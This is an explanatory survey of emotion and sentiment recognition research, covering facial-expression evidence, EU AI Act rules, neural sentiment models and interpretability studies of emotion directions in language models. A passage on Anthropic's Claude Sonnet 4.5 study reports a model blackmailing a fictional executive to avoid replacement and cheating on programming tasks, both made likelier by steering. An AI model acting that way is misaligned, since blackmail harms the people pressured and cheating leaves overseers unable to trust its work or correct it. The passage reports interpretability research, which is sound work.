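Barrett and colleagues were mainly concerned with faces. Their review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to Child Emotion Lab's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* (2019), a page from a co-author's university. They tested what they call the common view, that a scowl indicates anger, a smile happiness, and so on for Ekman's six emotions. For an observer to infer a feeling from a face in this way, the link between them has to meet three conditions:

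- **Reliability:** people usually make the movement when they have the emotion.
- **Specificity:** they seldom make it otherwise.
- **Generalisability:** both of these hold across situations and cultures.

Even if people reliably scowl more when they are angry, most of their scowls may have other causes. Suppose an office worker is angry in 50 of 1,000 moments, and scowls in 30% of the angry moments and 10% of the others. That gives 15 angry scowls and 95 scowls from concentration, confusion or bright sunlight. The worker is three times as likely to scowl when angry, but a program that reports anger at every scowl would be right only 14% of the time (15 of 110 scowls).

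The measured reliability was low. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 76 studies, covering 4,487 people. On average, people made the predicted facial movements in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The intensity of the movements correlated at 0.31 with measures of the emotion. Few studies reported how often people made the movements without the emotion, so nobody could calculate overall specificity.

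Actors' facial expressions do not seem to follow the predicted patterns closely either. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that evoked 13 kinds of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions.

Much of the support for the common view comes from experiments in which people matched photographs of posed faces to a short list of emotion words. The list influences their answers. People who can choose only from the six emotions usually call a scowling face angry, but they may call it determined or puzzled when those options are included. People agree much less when they have to supply their own words.

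Results from small, remote societies vary even more. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea consistently interpret the wide-eyed, gasping face, supposedly a universal sign of fear, as a threat. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, only 12 of 27 people with little outside contact reliably matched that face to a story about fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) concludes that people interpret faces using what their culture has taught them about emotion. But the Hadza could tell pleasant expressions from unpleasant ones, so faces may convey valence more consistently than specific emotions.

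Context can also change how people interpret a face. *Context Reconsidered*, a later article by Barrett, uses a close-up of a woman who appears distressed. The full photograph shows the tennis player Serena Williams celebrating after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

Barrett and colleagues considered it premature to use software to draw conclusions about feelings from facial movements alone. They accepted that these movements carry some information, since people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but people also scowl for many other reasons.

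### Replies to the review

Defenders of a link between faces and emotions have disputed how weak it is. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) extended the meta-analysis in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* and concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. The average effect size for emotions and their predicted expressions occurring together was 0.13 when only full expressions counted and 0.23 when partial ones did too. The intensity of the emotion and the intensity of the expression had a correlation of 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

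Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They point out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology.

Both interpretations can be correct. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotions influence faces, but its square is 0.09, so the intensity of someone's expression accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the reported emotion. That may be enough for a psychologist to compare large groups, but not for a manager to judge how one employee feels.

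Others argue that Barrett and colleagues tested too narrow a theory. *Mapping the Passions* (2019), by Cowen, Sauter, Tracy and Keltner, appeared alongside the review and proposed moving beyond six emotions and their standard facial expressions. Keltner and Cordaro, in *Debate*, an online exchange with their critics Fridlund and Russell, accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and emphasise the voice, gaze, touch and movements of the head and body. This makes the theory more plausible but does little to help software that analyses only faces.

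Alan Cowen and colleagues also looked for evidence outside the laboratory, using neural networks to find 16 kinds of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries (abstract reproduced on a blog by Bownds, 2020, in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*). Each kind was more common in certain contexts, such as weddings or sporting competitions, and these associations were about 70% the same across 12 regions of the world. This is evidence against the idea that expressions depend mostly on local custom. It does not show what the people in the videos felt, because the study compared expressions with situations, and many people smile at weddings whether or not they are happy.

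### Systems that label expressions and systems that infer feelings

The review's criticism applies most strongly to software whose developers claim it can detect what a person feels. Barrett and colleagues cite Microsoft, which said its Emotion API could identify feelings from images of faces and described the expressions as universal. Developers make no such claim for software that finds smiling faces in a photo collection or counts how often a patient's brow moves, and they can check its results against those of human coders.

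The scores in this field also differ in what they measure. Listeners labeled the Aibo recordings, while Dellaert and colleagues took their labels from the instructions given to speakers. Picard and colleagues came closest to measuring felt emotion, because their labels recorded what the person was trying to feel. It would be misleading for a company to use any of these scores to advertise a product as detecting employees' true feelings.

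The review concentrated on faces and did not assess the evidence on voices in similar detail, but the same conditions apply to both. A raised voice is a useful sign of anger only if angry people usually raise their voices and other people seldom do, but almost anyone speaks louder in a noisy room.

### Multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

Barrett and colleagues suggested combining many weak signs, such as facial movements, posture, tone of voice and heart rate, with information about the situation and the individual. Multimodal models make part of this practical because they can process sound, images and text together. For example, such a model can take into account that a person with a tense face has just said "I can't find my keys".

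Companies are already building such models into products. In July 2026, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported from the World AI Conference in *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026). The exhibits included a ring that monitors its wearer's emotional health and a machine that describes a visitor's "voice personality" from a short speech. One company presented a tutoring program that follows a student's voice and words and adjusts its explanations and pace to the student's mood.

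The report describes the technology as at an early stage. Background noise in the hall and visitors' random mannerisms made the systems less stable and less accurate. Developers also lacked data, because it is hard to label emotions well on a large scale. Both problems had already come up in the 2009 competition. The report is evidence of commercial interest and remaining difficulties, but it gives no test scores, so it doesn't show how much better these systems are than the models that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested.

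### The EU's rules on emotion recognition

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, so a European school that used a program to infer pupils' emotions from their voices would probably be breaking the law. The ban also covers selling a system for this purpose, so it affects the makers of hiring software as well as employers.

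The reasons given in the Act's preamble closely match those in the review by Barrett and colleagues. The preamble says that expressions of emotion vary across cultures, situations and even within one person, and it lists the same shortcomings: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. It also mentions the imbalance of power at work and in education, where people may be unable to refuse.

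The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning personal data derived from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Such data can come from faces, voices and heart rates. Detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, counts only if the system uses it to infer an emotion. Physical states such as pain and tiredness are not emotions under the Act.

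Written words are not biometric data, so ordinary sentiment analysis falls outside the definition. The ban itself does not mention biometric data, which left some doubt about text, but in February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that interpreted the ban as limited to biometric data too. The guidelines do not bind courts. Under this interpretation, an employer may run a sentiment classifier on the wording of staff emails without breaching the ban, although data protection law still applies. Inferring the same employees' emotions from how they type would be prohibited, because typing rhythm is a behavioural characteristic. The ban would also cover a program that analyses speakers' tone of voice in a meeting, but not one that analyses only the transcript.

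Outside work and education, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Whoever uses such a system must inform the people exposed to it, with exceptions for some law enforcement. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The proposal did not change the ban at work and in education or the definition of emotion recognition, which is based on biometric data.

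## Neural networks and pretrained language models

Until the 2010s, people usually chose a classifier's features, such as single words, word pairs or tags for negation. A neural network learns its own features. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a nonlinear function to the total and passes the output to the next layer. During training, a program compares the network's answers with the correct ones and works backwards through the layers, changing each weight slightly to reduce the error. The numbers produced by the inner layers become the network's features, although nobody has specified what any of them should mean.

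Neural networks need a lot of training data. Researchers first supplied it by labelling phrases as well as whole sentences. Later they had the networks predict missing or upcoming text, which requires no labels.

### The Stanford Sentiment Treebank

For years, bag-of-words classifiers had been at most 80% accurate on single sentences. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) presented a dataset for training networks to model how words combine.

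The Stanford Sentiment Treebank uses 10,662 excerpts from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews that Pang and Lee had collected. A parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, divided these into 11,855 sentences and 215,154 phrases. Three online workers rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive, seeing the phrases in random order so that the rest of the sentence could not influence them. Most short phrases were rated neutral, and longer phrases tended to express stronger opinions.

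The researchers then trained a network that combines words in the order given by the parse tree. It processes "not very good" like this:

1. Each word has a vector of about 30 numbers, which are random at the start of training.
2. The tree joins "very" and "good" first, so the network calculates a vector for "very good" from the vectors of the two words.
3. It combines the result with the vector for "not" in the same way, which gives a vector for the whole phrase.
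4. A classifier converts the vector of every word and phrase into probabilities for five labels, from very negative to very positive. In training, errors at any point in the tree change the word vectors, the combining formula and the classifier.

The simplest formula for combining two vectors, *b* and *c*, is

p = tanh(W[b; c])

Here [*b*; *c*] is the vectors *b* and *c* placed end to end, *W* is a table of weights, and tanh is a function that keeps each number between −1 and 1. The formula adds separate contributions from *b* and *c*, which works poorly for negation. Suppose *g* is 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and *n* is 1 after "not" and 0 otherwise. In a weighted sum, *un* + *vg*, the weight *v* must be positive for "good" to score higher than "bad". But then "not good" (*u* + *v*) also scores higher than "not bad" (*u* − *v*), whatever the value of *u*. Adding a term that multiplies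 *n* by *g* solves the problem, because *vg* − 2*vng* equals *vg* without "not" and −*vg* with it.

Socher and colleagues therefore added products to the formula:

p = tanh([b; c]ᵀV[b; c] + W[b; c])

For each number in the new vector, V contains a weight for the product of every pair of numbers in [b; c]. A network without V can approximate these products through the tanh function, but less directly.

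The two-way test leaves out neutral sentences and asks whether each of the remaining 1,821 test sentences is positive or negative.

| System | Two labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, single words | 79.4% | 40.7% |
| Naive Bayes, single words | 81.8% | 41.0% |
| Naive Bayes, word pairs | 83.1% | 41.9% |
| Average of word vectors, ignoring order | 80.1% | 32.7% |
| Tree network without products | 82.4% | 43.2% |
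| Tree network with products | 85.4% | 45.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, the dataset and the network together raised accuracy from 80% to 85.4%. Naive Bayes with word pairs reached 83.1% on the same data, so more than half of the gain probably came from the phrase labels. The network scored 2.3 percentage points higher than naive Bayes, a difference of about 42 test sentences.

The network had a much larger lead on negation. The researchers took 21 positive sentences, such as "I liked every single minute of this film", and wrote a negated version of each. The network correctly changed its label from positive to negative in 15 cases, and naive Bayes in 4. A second set contained negated negative sentences, such as "The movie was not terrible". This means that the movie was less bad than a terrible one, not that it was good, so the test was whether the negation made the score less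 negative. The network passed in 82% of cases and naive Bayes in 27%. VADER's fixed rule reverses the score of "terrible" and would rate the movie as good.

Sentences that contrasted two parts with "but" were still difficult. In 131 test sentences, the parts before and after "but" had different labels. One critic, for example, admits that a film has "slow and repetitive parts" but finds "just enough spice" in it. The network labelled both parts and their combination correctly in 41% of these sentences, compared with 27% for naive Bayes.

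### Kim's network, BERT and RoBERTa

A year later, Yoon Kim got better results without a parse tree. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014), Kim used filters, which are sets of weights that slide along a sentence and cover three, four or five words at a time. The network keeps only each filter's highest value, so a filter that responds to phrases like "not worth seeing" can detect them anywhere in the sentence.

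Kim used word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion words of news. With these vectors, the network classified 88.1% of the sentences correctly. When it started with random vectors, it classified only 82.7% correctly, less than the tree network. The unlabelled news text therefore contributed more than the filters did. Training on labelled sentences also helped separate antonyms. The nearest word to "bad" was "good" in the original vectors and "terrible" after training.

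Unlike Kim's network, BERT, which Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google released in 2018, adjusts each word's vector to its sentence. It is a transformer, a type of network in which every layer updates each word's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors of the other words. The network learns how to set these weights, so a "not" several words away can change the vector for "good". Developers train BERT in two stages:

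1. **Pretraining.** A program hides about 15% of the words in a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles, and the network learns to predict them from the words on both sides.
2. **Fine-tuning.** The developers add a small classifier and train the whole network briefly on labelled sentences.

RoBERTa, which researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington released in 2019, kept BERT's design but was trained longer on about ten times as much text.

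| Year | System | Text used before the labelled sentences | Accuracy on two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Tree network | none | 85.4% |
| 2014 | Kim's network | news, for the word vectors | 88.1% |
| 2018 | BERT (large version) | books and Wikipedia | 94.9% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | books, Wikipedia, news and web pages | 96.4% |

The last figure comes from the 872 sentences that the dataset sets aside for choosing a system's settings. BERT scored 93.2% on the same sentences in the RoBERTa paper's comparison. Testing on these sentences slightly overstates accuracy, but the error rate had still fallen by about three-quarters in six years, with few changes to the labelled data.

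Gosai and colleagues give a similar range, 94% to 97%, for transformers on film-review benchmarks in general, compared with 90% to 93% for earlier recurrent networks. They add that sarcasm and reviews longer than a transformer's input limit still caused errors.

### DeepMoji

Pretraining can also use labels that writers supply unintentionally, like the emoticons in Go and colleagues' tweets. In 2017 Bjarke Felbo and colleagues extended the idea with a network called DeepMoji. They collected about 1.2 billion tweets that contained at least one of 64 common emoji, removed the emoji, and trained the network to predict which one the writer had used.

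A network trained to predict only a smile or a frown learns little more than polarity, while one trained to predict 64 emoji has to make finer distinctions. For example, to predict an eye roll after "I love how you never reply", it has to treat the praise as insincere.

Felbo and colleagues then replaced the part of the network that predicted emoji and fine-tuned the rest, one layer at a time, on other tasks. Each of the five training sets below had at most 1,000 labelled examples.

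| Task | Previous best F1 | DeepMoji's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fear, joy and sadness in the 2007 news headlines | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Emotions in tweets about the Olympics | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Emotions in people's accounts of their own experiences | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Sarcasm in online debates, first set | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Sarcasm in online debates, second set | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Pretraining on tweets therefore also helped the network with longer and more formal writing, although it helped least with headlines. A version pretrained only on clearly positive and negative emoji did worse, which suggests that the finer distinctions between emoji mattered. About half of the posts in the sarcasm datasets were sarcastic, far more than in an ordinary forum.

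### The sentiment neuron

Also in 2017, researchers at OpenAI found that a network could learn polarity without any labels, even emoji. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next character (strictly, the next byte) from those before it. A recurrent network processes text in order and keeps a running summary as a fixed set of numbers, in this case 4,096, one for each unit. Training took a month on four graphics processors.

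To classify a text, the researchers ran it through the network, took the final values of the 4,096 units, and trained a simple regression on them with labelled examples. This method reached 91.8% on the Stanford sentences, beating the previous best of 90.2% from a combination of 30 models. They used only the labels for the 6,920 whole training sentences, not the tens of thousands of phrase labels. On the five-label version, the method reached 52.9%, slightly below the previous best of 53.6%.

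The method also needed very few labels. OpenAI's post about the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), reports that 11 labelled sentences were enough to match Kim's network and 232 to match the previous best. These figures come from averages over 100 runs, so an unlucky choice of 11 sentences could do worse.

The regression penalised large weights in a way that reduces most of them to zero. It used surprisingly few units, one of which stood out. Radford and colleagues tested this unit on the IMDb reviews by classifying a review as positive when the unit's value was above a chosen threshold. The unit alone classified 92.30% of the 25,000 test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together, a difference of about 145 reviews. An SVM with naive Bayes weights and sequences of up to three words had reached 91.87%, and the best system at the time had reached 94.09%.

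This helps explain why so few labels were enough. The unit already separated most favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, so the labels only had to show which end of its range was favourable and where to put the threshold.

The unit's value changed as the network processed a review, moving sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous" and at the ends of phrases. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", it fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

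Because the network predicted text, it could also generate reviews. The researchers fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote them and changed nothing else. At 1, the output included "Best hammock ever!" At −1, it included "A waste of time and money", but some of the negative reviews also contained praise, such as "Great little item", possibly because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The experiment shows that the unit influenced the network's output as well as reflecting its input.

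Nobody knows exactly why polarity ended up in a single unit. Radford and colleagues suggest that polarity is very useful for predicting the text of reviews. A review that begins with a complaint is likely to continue with words like "returned" and "refund", so a network that tracks the writer's opinion will make fewer errors.

The advantage was largely confined to text like the training data:

- On sentences from film and product reviews, the network beat Kim's by 5 to 6 percentage points. The product sentences came from Amazon, so the network had almost certainly processed many of them during training.
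- On short opinions from news articles, in the MPQA corpus, it scored 88.5%, slightly below Kim's 89.6%.
- On reviews of businesses from Yelp, accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labels increased 10,000-fold. It ended at 95.22%, below the 95.64% of a simple classifier that used sequences of up to five words.
- It did poorly at judging how closely two sentences were related in meaning when they described pictures or videos, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish".

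Yelp reviews discuss hospitality and atmosphere, which product reviews seldom mention. Yelp reviews are also longer, and the final values of the units depend too much on the last few sentences.

### Removing the sentiment neuron

Radford and colleagues concluded that the single unit contained almost all the information the network retained about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by retraining the classifier without that unit among its inputs.

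| Inputs to the classifier | Stanford sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 units | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| The sentiment neuron only | 88.5% | 91.5% |

Deleting the sentiment neuron made almost no difference to accuracy. On the Stanford sentences, most random selections of 100 other units did better than the neuron alone. The neuron is therefore sufficient for fairly good accuracy but not necessary, because other units contain much the same information. However, Donnelly and Roegiest deleted it only from the classifier, after the network had processed the text, so their test does not show what the network would have generated without it.

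They also showed how much the last words mattered. A dictionary program would count an added "Wonderful" only once, wherever it appeared, but adding it to the end of every Stanford sentence reduced the accuracy of a classifier using all the units from 91.8% to 52.2%, presumably because the classifier then labeled nearly everything positive. On the much longer IMDb reviews, one added word had little effect, but ten reduced accuracy to about 50%. When the researchers averaged each unit over the whole text instead of taking its final value, the added word barely reduced accuracy, but accuracy on unaltered short reviews was lower.

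### A sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia

Information about polarity can be spread across many units. If a network represents each word as a vector of several hundred numbers, a fixed weighted sum of those numbers can measure polarity even if no single number does. Researchers call such a set of weights a direction, because it corresponds to a line through the space of possible vectors. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, which are small by current standards.

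Researchers wrote short reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and recorded the model's internal vectors for the adjectives. The simplest way to find a sentiment direction is to subtract the average vector of the negative adjectives from that of the positive ones. Four other methods, including clustering, which did not use the labels, gave similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99.

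The direction also worked on ordinary web text. GPT-4 labeled the words with the most extreme scores as positive or negative, and its labels matched the direction in 78% to 89% of cases, depending on the method. In a set of 27 negated phrases, the score usually changed sign between the first and tenth layers of GPT-2. In "You never fail", for example, "fail" went from negative to positive.

A correlation like this could exist even if the model never used the direction. The researchers therefore ran three kinds of intervention.

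Tigges and colleagues ran a positive and a negative text through Pythia and replaced the first text's score on the sentiment direction with the second's, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. If the model uses the direction, its answer should change. On template reviews, the best direction reversed the answer every time. On phrases from the Stanford dataset, it did so 53.5% of the time, compared with 12% to 17% for directions found by simpler methods and 0.6% for a random direction. The best direction came from a search for whatever changed the model's answers most. Tigges and colleagues warn that such a search can fit its training examples too closely, though the Stanford phrases were not among those examples.

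They deleted the direction from every word in every layer, using Stanford examples that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would get 50%, so the model lost 76% of its advantage over chance. Deleting random directions had almost no effect.

They also used a technique called steering, adding multiples of the direction while the model completed a favourable film review. Larger negative multiples made the completion more negative in tone, and it remained fairly coherent.

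Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, almost half of the drop from removing it everywhere. A comma has no polarity, so the model evidently stored a summary of the preceding words there. In stories about people who love or hate parties, changing the information at the commas had about as much effect as changing it at the words that expressed the preference. Full stops became more important as the researchers inserted more irrelevant text between the preference and the question. The sentiment neuron had similarly changed at the ends of phrases.

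Even without the direction, the model performed better than chance, so other parts of it also contributed. Tigges and colleagues suspect that the direction combines several more specific ones.

### Valence and arousal inside language models

In a 2026 paper, Choi and Weber applied similar methods to named emotions. They ran the Reddit comments from GoEmotions through Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B and trained a classifier for each pair of emotions to tell the two apart from the model's internal vectors. They treated each classifier's accuracy as the distance between its two emotions. If a classifier could hardly distinguish annoyance from anger, for example, the two were close together. They used these distances to map the emotions at each layer and compared each map with ANEW's human ratings of valence and arousal.

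The maps resembled the ratings more than chance would predict in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. Many were roughly V-shaped, with neutral at the point and the pleasant and unpleasant emotions on separate arms, since strong feelings of either kind tend to be high in arousal. But Choi and Weber built the maps only from comments that the models had labelled correctly, which were a minority and probably the clearest cases. A two-dimensional map also leaves out much of the information, because the distances varied along many more dimensions.

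Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for the two scales directly in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models:

1. They ran GoEmotions comments through each model and averaged the internal vectors for each emotion, then subtracted the average for neutral comments.
2. They asked the model to rate the name of each emotion for valence and arousal.
3. They used regression to find the two directions that best predicted these ratings from the vectors, and adjusted them to be perpendicular.

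The emotions form a rough ring along the two directions, similar to one that psychologists have drawn from human ratings. In Llama, the fitted scores correlated at 0.97 with the model's ratings of valence and 0.87 with its ratings of arousal. These correlations are high partly because the regression had only 27 emotions to fit. A better test used 44,728 English words with human ratings, none of which were used to find the directions. The correlations were 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. Single words give little evidence of arousal, and earlier research had found the same gap between valence and arousal.

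To test whether the directions affected the model's output, Sun and colleagues steered Llama along them as it answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts. VADER and a trained model scored the answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the strongest steering raised valence by 0.75 or lowered it by 0.73. It raised arousal by 0.50 but lowered it by only 0.16. Steering towards either end of the valence scale also raised arousal, so the two were not fully independent. The scores measure the tone of the model's text and do not show whether the model itself was in a pleasant or unpleasant state.

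Similar research has begun on models that process speech. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) looks for individual neurons that respond to particular emotions and tests them by switching them off and by using them to steer the model. Some of the effects carried over to other datasets.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed study of this kind comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time of the research.

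The researchers listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, without using the word or its synonyms. They then ran the stories through the model and, for each emotion, averaged the model's internal vectors from the 50th token onwards (a token is a word or part of a word). To get one vector for each emotion, they subtracted the average for all the emotions from that emotion's average and removed patterns that were common in neutral dialogues.

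The vectors for fear and anxiety were similar, as were those for joy and excitement. For the 45 emotions with human ratings, the main dimension of variation correlated with valence (0.81) and the second with arousal (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, since ordinary word vectors might show the same pattern.

In a harder test, the researchers checked whether the vectors respond to situations. They wrote 12 messages, including one about a daughter's first steps and one about an eviction notice, and the expected vector generally responded to each. Some of the messages contained clues such as "grateful" or "I feel terrible", so they didn't test inference alone. In a better test, the researchers changed only the dose in a message from someone who felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, raising it from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams. The vector for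 "terrified" became more active in the model's later layers, although the writer expressed only relief. A researcher would have had to enter the link between the dose and the danger into the Affective Reasoner by hand.

The example also shows that these vectors do more than detect the user's mood. Their response reflected the danger of the situation and was strongest just before the model's reply. The researchers found separate sets of vectors for the emotions of whoever is speaking and of the other person in the conversation. These sets did not depend on whether the speaker was a user, the AI assistant or a fictional character.

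Sofroniew and colleagues tested the vectors' influence by steering. When the model chose between pairs of activities, steering with "blissful" while it processed an activity made it choose that activity more often, and "hostile" had the opposite effect. In another experiment, an earlier version of the model played an AI assistant at a fictional company. The scenario included information that the assistant was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, the model tried to blackmail him in 22% of runs. A moderate amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and the same amount of "calm" reduced it to zero. Steering with either "happy" or "sad" also reduced blackmail, so valence alone does not explain the results.

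The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. As they increased the "desperate" vector from its lowest setting to its highest, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, the model's written reasoning showed no obvious sign of emotion. Sentiment analysis of that text would have missed the change that made cheating more likely.

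Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply any subjective experience. Predicting what a frustrated customer will write next is easier with a representation of frustration, so training on human text can lead a model to form one whether or not it feels anything. The vectors responded in broadly similar ways before and after the model was trained as an assistant, which supports this explanation.

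Unlike moods, the vectors mostly follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. A person who has had bad news usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers trained a classifier to find a lasting emotional state for each speaker, using dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. It did well on dialogues like those in its training data, but the passages it scored highest in ordinary documents had little emotional content. A lasting state could still exist in a form that the classifier missed. The vectors respond to the sadness of a user or a character in a story as well as the assistant's, so an active "sad" vector is not enough to show that the model itself is sad.

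## How prompted large language models compare with earlier systems

A user can get sentiment labels from an LLM by describing the task in ordinary language and supplying the text, without first compiling a dictionary or collecting training examples. By 2023, LLMs used this way could tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones about as well as fine-tuned models. Results have been more mixed for neutral texts, specific emotions and aspects. Some studies also compared LLMs with earlier systems that were poorly suited to the test.

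### From an instruction to a label

*Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on product reviews. The prompt named two permitted answers, "positive" and "negative", and ended with "Respond with a single word only." A test of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. A program joins the instruction and one review into a single text and sends it to the model. In zero-shot labelling, the model receives nothing else. In few-shot labelling, the program also includes a few texts with their correct labels.
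2. The model calculates a score for every token that could come next. Many recent models write out some reasoning before the answer.
3. The software converts the scores to probabilities and draws a token at random according to them. A setting called temperature determines how strongly the draw favours the most probable token.
4. The program looks for a permitted label in the answer and records it.

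Examples in a prompt show the model which format to use and how the annotators applied the labels. Unlike fine-tuning, they do not change the model's weights.

Temperature matters most for borderline texts. Suppose "positive" and "neutral" are the only plausible answers, and the score for "positive" is higher by *d*. At temperature *T*, the probability of "positive" is

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

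If *d* and *T* are both 1, the probability is 0.73, so two runs on the same review would give different labels 2 × 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 39% of the time. If *d* is still 1 but the temperature is 0.1, the probability is 0.99995, and repeated runs would nearly always agree. If the review is clear enough for *d* to be 8, the probability is above 0.999 at either temperature. The test of product reviews used the providers' default temperature of 1.

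Klähn, Borst-Graetz and Burghardt (2025), in *From dictionaries to LLMs*, tested many methods on German texts. They chose a temperature of 0.1 because zero, although it made the labels slightly more accurate, led to more unusable answers. One model, Gemma 2 9B, gave no valid label for most of the texts, probably because it had no specific training in German. A version fine-tuned on German did well.

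How researchers treat missing answers can change how models rank. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, tested six LLMs on 1,274 Turkish product reviews. One of them, GPT-OSS 20B, wrote long passages of reasoning about 148 reviews without reaching a label. Its published accuracy of 79.0%, the highest of the six, covers only the reviews it labelled. If the missing answers count as errors, its accuracy falls to 69.9%, the lowest.

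### Labels, cost and speed

The three main kinds of system need different resources:

| | Dictionary | Fine-tuned model | Prompted LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled texts | none | usually hundreds or thousands | none, or a few examples |
| Change of task | new word list | new labels and more training | new instruction |
| Hardware | any laptop | a laptop or one graphics card | one or more large graphics cards, or a paid service |
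| Speed | very fast | moderate | slow |
| Repeated runs | same result | same result | can differ |
| Explanation | the matching words | hard to obtain | written on request, but may not reflect how the model chose the label |

Klähn and colleagues' dictionaries ran in seconds on an ordinary laptop. An LLM with about 8 billion parameters needed roughly 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which some gaming computers have. Llama 3.1 70B needed about 148 gigabytes, spread over eight professional graphics cards, and was by far the slowest.

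Most of the spending on a fine-tuned model comes before it labels its first text, whereas an LLM requires payment or computing time for every text. An LLM is therefore attractive for labelling a few thousand survey answers, and a fine-tuned model for a stream of millions of reviews. Providers can also change or withdraw a commercial LLM, which makes studies that use it hard to repeat.

Price can matter more than accuracy when choosing between LLMs. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models for Persian Sentiment Analysis* (Tohidi, Dashtipour and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on the same Persian social media posts. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, but the best three models did not differ significantly, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most cost-efficient.

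### Thirteen tasks in 2023

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2023) made the first broad comparison in *Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, which covered 13 tasks and 26 datasets. They gave four LLMs, including the May 2023 version of ChatGPT, a short prompt for each task. They also fine-tuned T5, a much smaller pretrained model with 770 million parameters, on each dataset's full training set, which ranged from 605 to 585,000 examples.

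| Task | Measure | ChatGPT, zero-shot | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews, two labels | accuracy | 94.2% | 93.9% |
| Stanford film-review sentences, two labels | accuracy | 93.6% | 93.2% |
| Stanford film-review sentences, five labels | accuracy | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Yelp reviews, one to five stars | accuracy | 52.4% | 65.6% |
| Restaurant reviews, polarity of a given aspect | accuracy | 82.8% | 83.7% |
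| Restaurant reviews, finding aspects and their polarity | F1 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Opinions that reviewers only imply | accuracy | 55.0% | 67.1% |
| Irony in tweets | F1 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Four emotions in tweets | macro F1 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Zhang and colleagues used at most 500 test texts from each dataset, so a score of 80% could be off by about 3.5 percentage points in either direction. The differences on two-label reviews are far smaller than this, but the differences on five-label reviews are clearly larger. Across the nine sentiment classification datasets, ChatGPT averaged 97% of T5's score.

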